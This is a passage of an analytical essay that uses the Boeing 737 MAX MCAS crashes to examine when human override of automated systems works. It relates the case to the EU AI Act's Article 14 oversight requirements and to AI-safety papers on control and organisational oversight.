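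People who oversee machines seem to notice when their choices are not real. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These results concern how responsible people feel, so they cannot show how much control anyone had on the MAX. But they suggest that a nominal power to intervene may not even make people feel responsible.

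### The five conditions on each flight

These accounts use different terms, but five practical conditions cover most of what they imply for a pilot facing a false MCAS activation. In the table, a "safe state" means MCAS can no longer act and the pilots can hold the aircraft level without exhausting effort.

| Flight | Knowing the system exists | Recognising the fault | Having time to diagnose it | Having controls that still work | Being able to restore a safe state |
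|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 043 | No; captain suspected the Speed Trim System | Yes, after 3 min 40 s | Yes | Yes | Yes; crew trimmed by hand and landed |
| 610 | No | No | Yes, over nine minutes, but with constant distractions | Yes, but crew never tried the cutout switches | Yes, until about the last minute |
| 302 | Partly; notices to pilots described its effects but did not name it | Probably; first officer proposed the cutout after about 35 s | Barely | Partly; cutout stopped MCAS, but the wheel was no help | Yes before the cutout; doubtful afterwards and impossible by the end |

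The crew of flight 610 failed to recognise the fault. They had time and working controls, and for most of the flight they could have made the aircraft safe. Knowing about MCAS would probably have helped them, but the captain of flight 043 managed without it because he knew that the stabilizer was moving by itself and which switches would stop it.

His success qualifies a point in *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020), which holds that knowing the sensors disagree does not help pilots unless they also know how the disagreement may affect MCAS. This is a fair criticism of relying on the AOA DISAGREE alert, but a pilot could also notice the stabilizer moving and stop it without knowing that a sensor had failed.

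The flight 302 crew stopped MCAS but could not restore a safe state. Lack of time contributed to this, because the crew disabled their electric trim before they had finished using it to correct the aircraft's trim.

The table shows what was missing on each flight, but it cannot establish how much each condition mattered or whether supplying it would have saved the aircraft. It compares three unplanned cases that differed in the size and experience of the crew, the sensor error, the speed and the altitude, and only the flight 302 crew could have read the notices.

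The two Lion Air flights are the better comparison because they involved the same aircraft with the same sensor error. They are fairly good evidence that recognizing the problem determined the outcome, although the crews also divided the work differently. The entries for flight 302 are less certain because nobody knows what its pilots thought was wrong.

### The stop button in Article 14

Lawmakers have faced a similar question about artificial intelligence. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Sterz and colleagues examine the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, shortly before the Act's final adoption. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

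- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Sterz and colleagues do not discuss the MAX, but flight 302 shows why the words "in a safe state" matter. The cutout switches were much like a stop button, and they stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still out of balance and gaining speed. The switches provided a "safe state" only if the term means just that the software has stopped. To protect the passengers, the term would also have had to require that whatever the software controls is safe.

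A narrower American certification rule, quoted by the NTSB, requires a design to permit "initial counteraction" of certain flight control failures without exceptional skill or strength, by switching off the system or moving the controls in the normal way. The flight 302 crew arguably managed this, and their worst difficulties came afterward.

Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14's list mentions a system's output but not its input, which may be just as important for an overseer to understand. MCAS is an example. It responded to a high angle-of-attack reading with nose-down trim, as its designers intended, but the reading was wrong.

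Another weakness of the list is that some items are much vaguer than others. An inspector can check for a stop button more easily than for a proper understanding of the system's limits. A provider could therefore find it easier to prove that the button works than that anyone will know when to press it. On flight 610, the pilots did not use the stabilizer trim cutout switches, although the switches worked.

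### The MAX in writing about AI

Writers on AI have used the MAX both to argue that operators need real ways to intervene and to criticise the organisations that build and regulate technology. Some describe the pilots' controls inaccurately, which affects the lesson they draw.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats MCAS as an example of excessive automation and points out that the manual did not mention it. The paper favours designs that combine a high degree of automation with a high degree of human control, so it objects to how Boeing automated the trim, not to automation in general. It also claims that Boeing had not trained pilots to switch to manual override. This is true of training specific to MCAS, but 737 pilots were supposed to know the runaway stabilizer procedure by heart. They lacked a clear reason to connect that procedure with what they were seeing.

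The 2025 paper *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* describes MCAS as a failure to design a proper hierarchy of control between AI and humans. It claims that the system could activate repeatedly "without human override" and that manual override took excessive force. The claim about force fits the trim wheel on flight 302. But the NTSB explains that pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with their thumb switches, and the captain of flight 610 did so more than 20 times. Because the MAX already had several overrides, the problem was harder to fix than a missing override would have been.

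The most recent of these arguments is about companies rather than pilots. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare the MAX with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and Three Mile Island in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. "Normalization of deviance" occurs when an organisation gradually comes to accept an unsafe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. They use the MAX mainly to illustrate the loss of independent oversight, since Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. They see the same weakness in AI companies that write, carry out and enforce their own safety tests.

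Barkett and colleagues write that the pilots on both lost flights were "unable to override the system before impact". This is misleading about flight 302, whose crew did disconnect MCAS, but the paper's main argument does not depend on it. They also recommend a form of override within companies, in which safety staff would have the authority to delay or stop a release and managers under pressure to ship could not overrule them. The flights suggest that such staff would also need to learn of a problem in time and be able to undo its effects. Barkett and colleagues accept that their comparison of three disasters can show how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often they do.

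*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which offers a general framework, defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using it for a specific task. Boeing's safety case gave the Lion Air crews a role, but nobody had told them about it. They did not know MCAS was there, so by this definition they were not overseeing it.

### Objections to the comparison with AI

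One objection is that pilots have seconds to act, while many people who oversee AI have hours. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a tool that ranks university applicants. An admissions officer can disregard its advice and report the problem later. Taking time to think doesn't make the officer's override harder, as it did for the pilots when the aircraft sped up and the controls grew heavier, and a colleague can give a second opinion.

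The objection is right that time matters, but the important quantity is the time available compared with the time needed. An override can succeed only if:

time to notice + diagnose + choose + act < time until recovery becomes impossible

The deadline for an effective override can move. The captain of flight 610 kept postponing it by trimming the nose up, but he did not use the extra minutes to diagnose the fault. Giving an overseer hours to intervene may likewise achieve little if nothing prompts them to suspect an error.

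Not all AI systems give people hours to intervene. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that highly autonomous systems typically work faster than people can react, which makes monitoring them in real time impossible. Slowing them down would make them easier to supervise but less valuable. The paper also warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even against contrary evidence, can turn oversight into a formality. The MAX pilots faced a different problem, since they were fighting the trim rather than trusting it.

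Another objection is that MCAS was a simple program with fixed rules. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* itself contrasts MCAS with systems that refine their behavior through learning. Engineers could describe all of MCAS's logic in a few lines, work out what a false reading would do, and correct the software by making it compare two sensors. They may have no complete description of a learning system, and testing one failure may reveal little about the next.

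This difference limits what we can learn from the MAX about finding and repairing faults in AI. It matters less for the lesson about operators, who had trouble with MCAS even though its rules were simple. A more complex system would not necessarily be harder to override. MCAS gave its users no explanation and did not appear in their manuals. A learning system that displays its inputs, signals when it is uncertain and acts slowly could be easier to supervise than MCAS, however complicated its inner workings.

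Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) raise a more basic challenge in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*. They argue that whether a human should have the last word depends on the context, and they examine cases in which the machine should start a transfer of authority. The redesigned MAX does a little of this, since its software turns MCAS off when the vanes disagree, without waiting for a pilot to recognise the fault.
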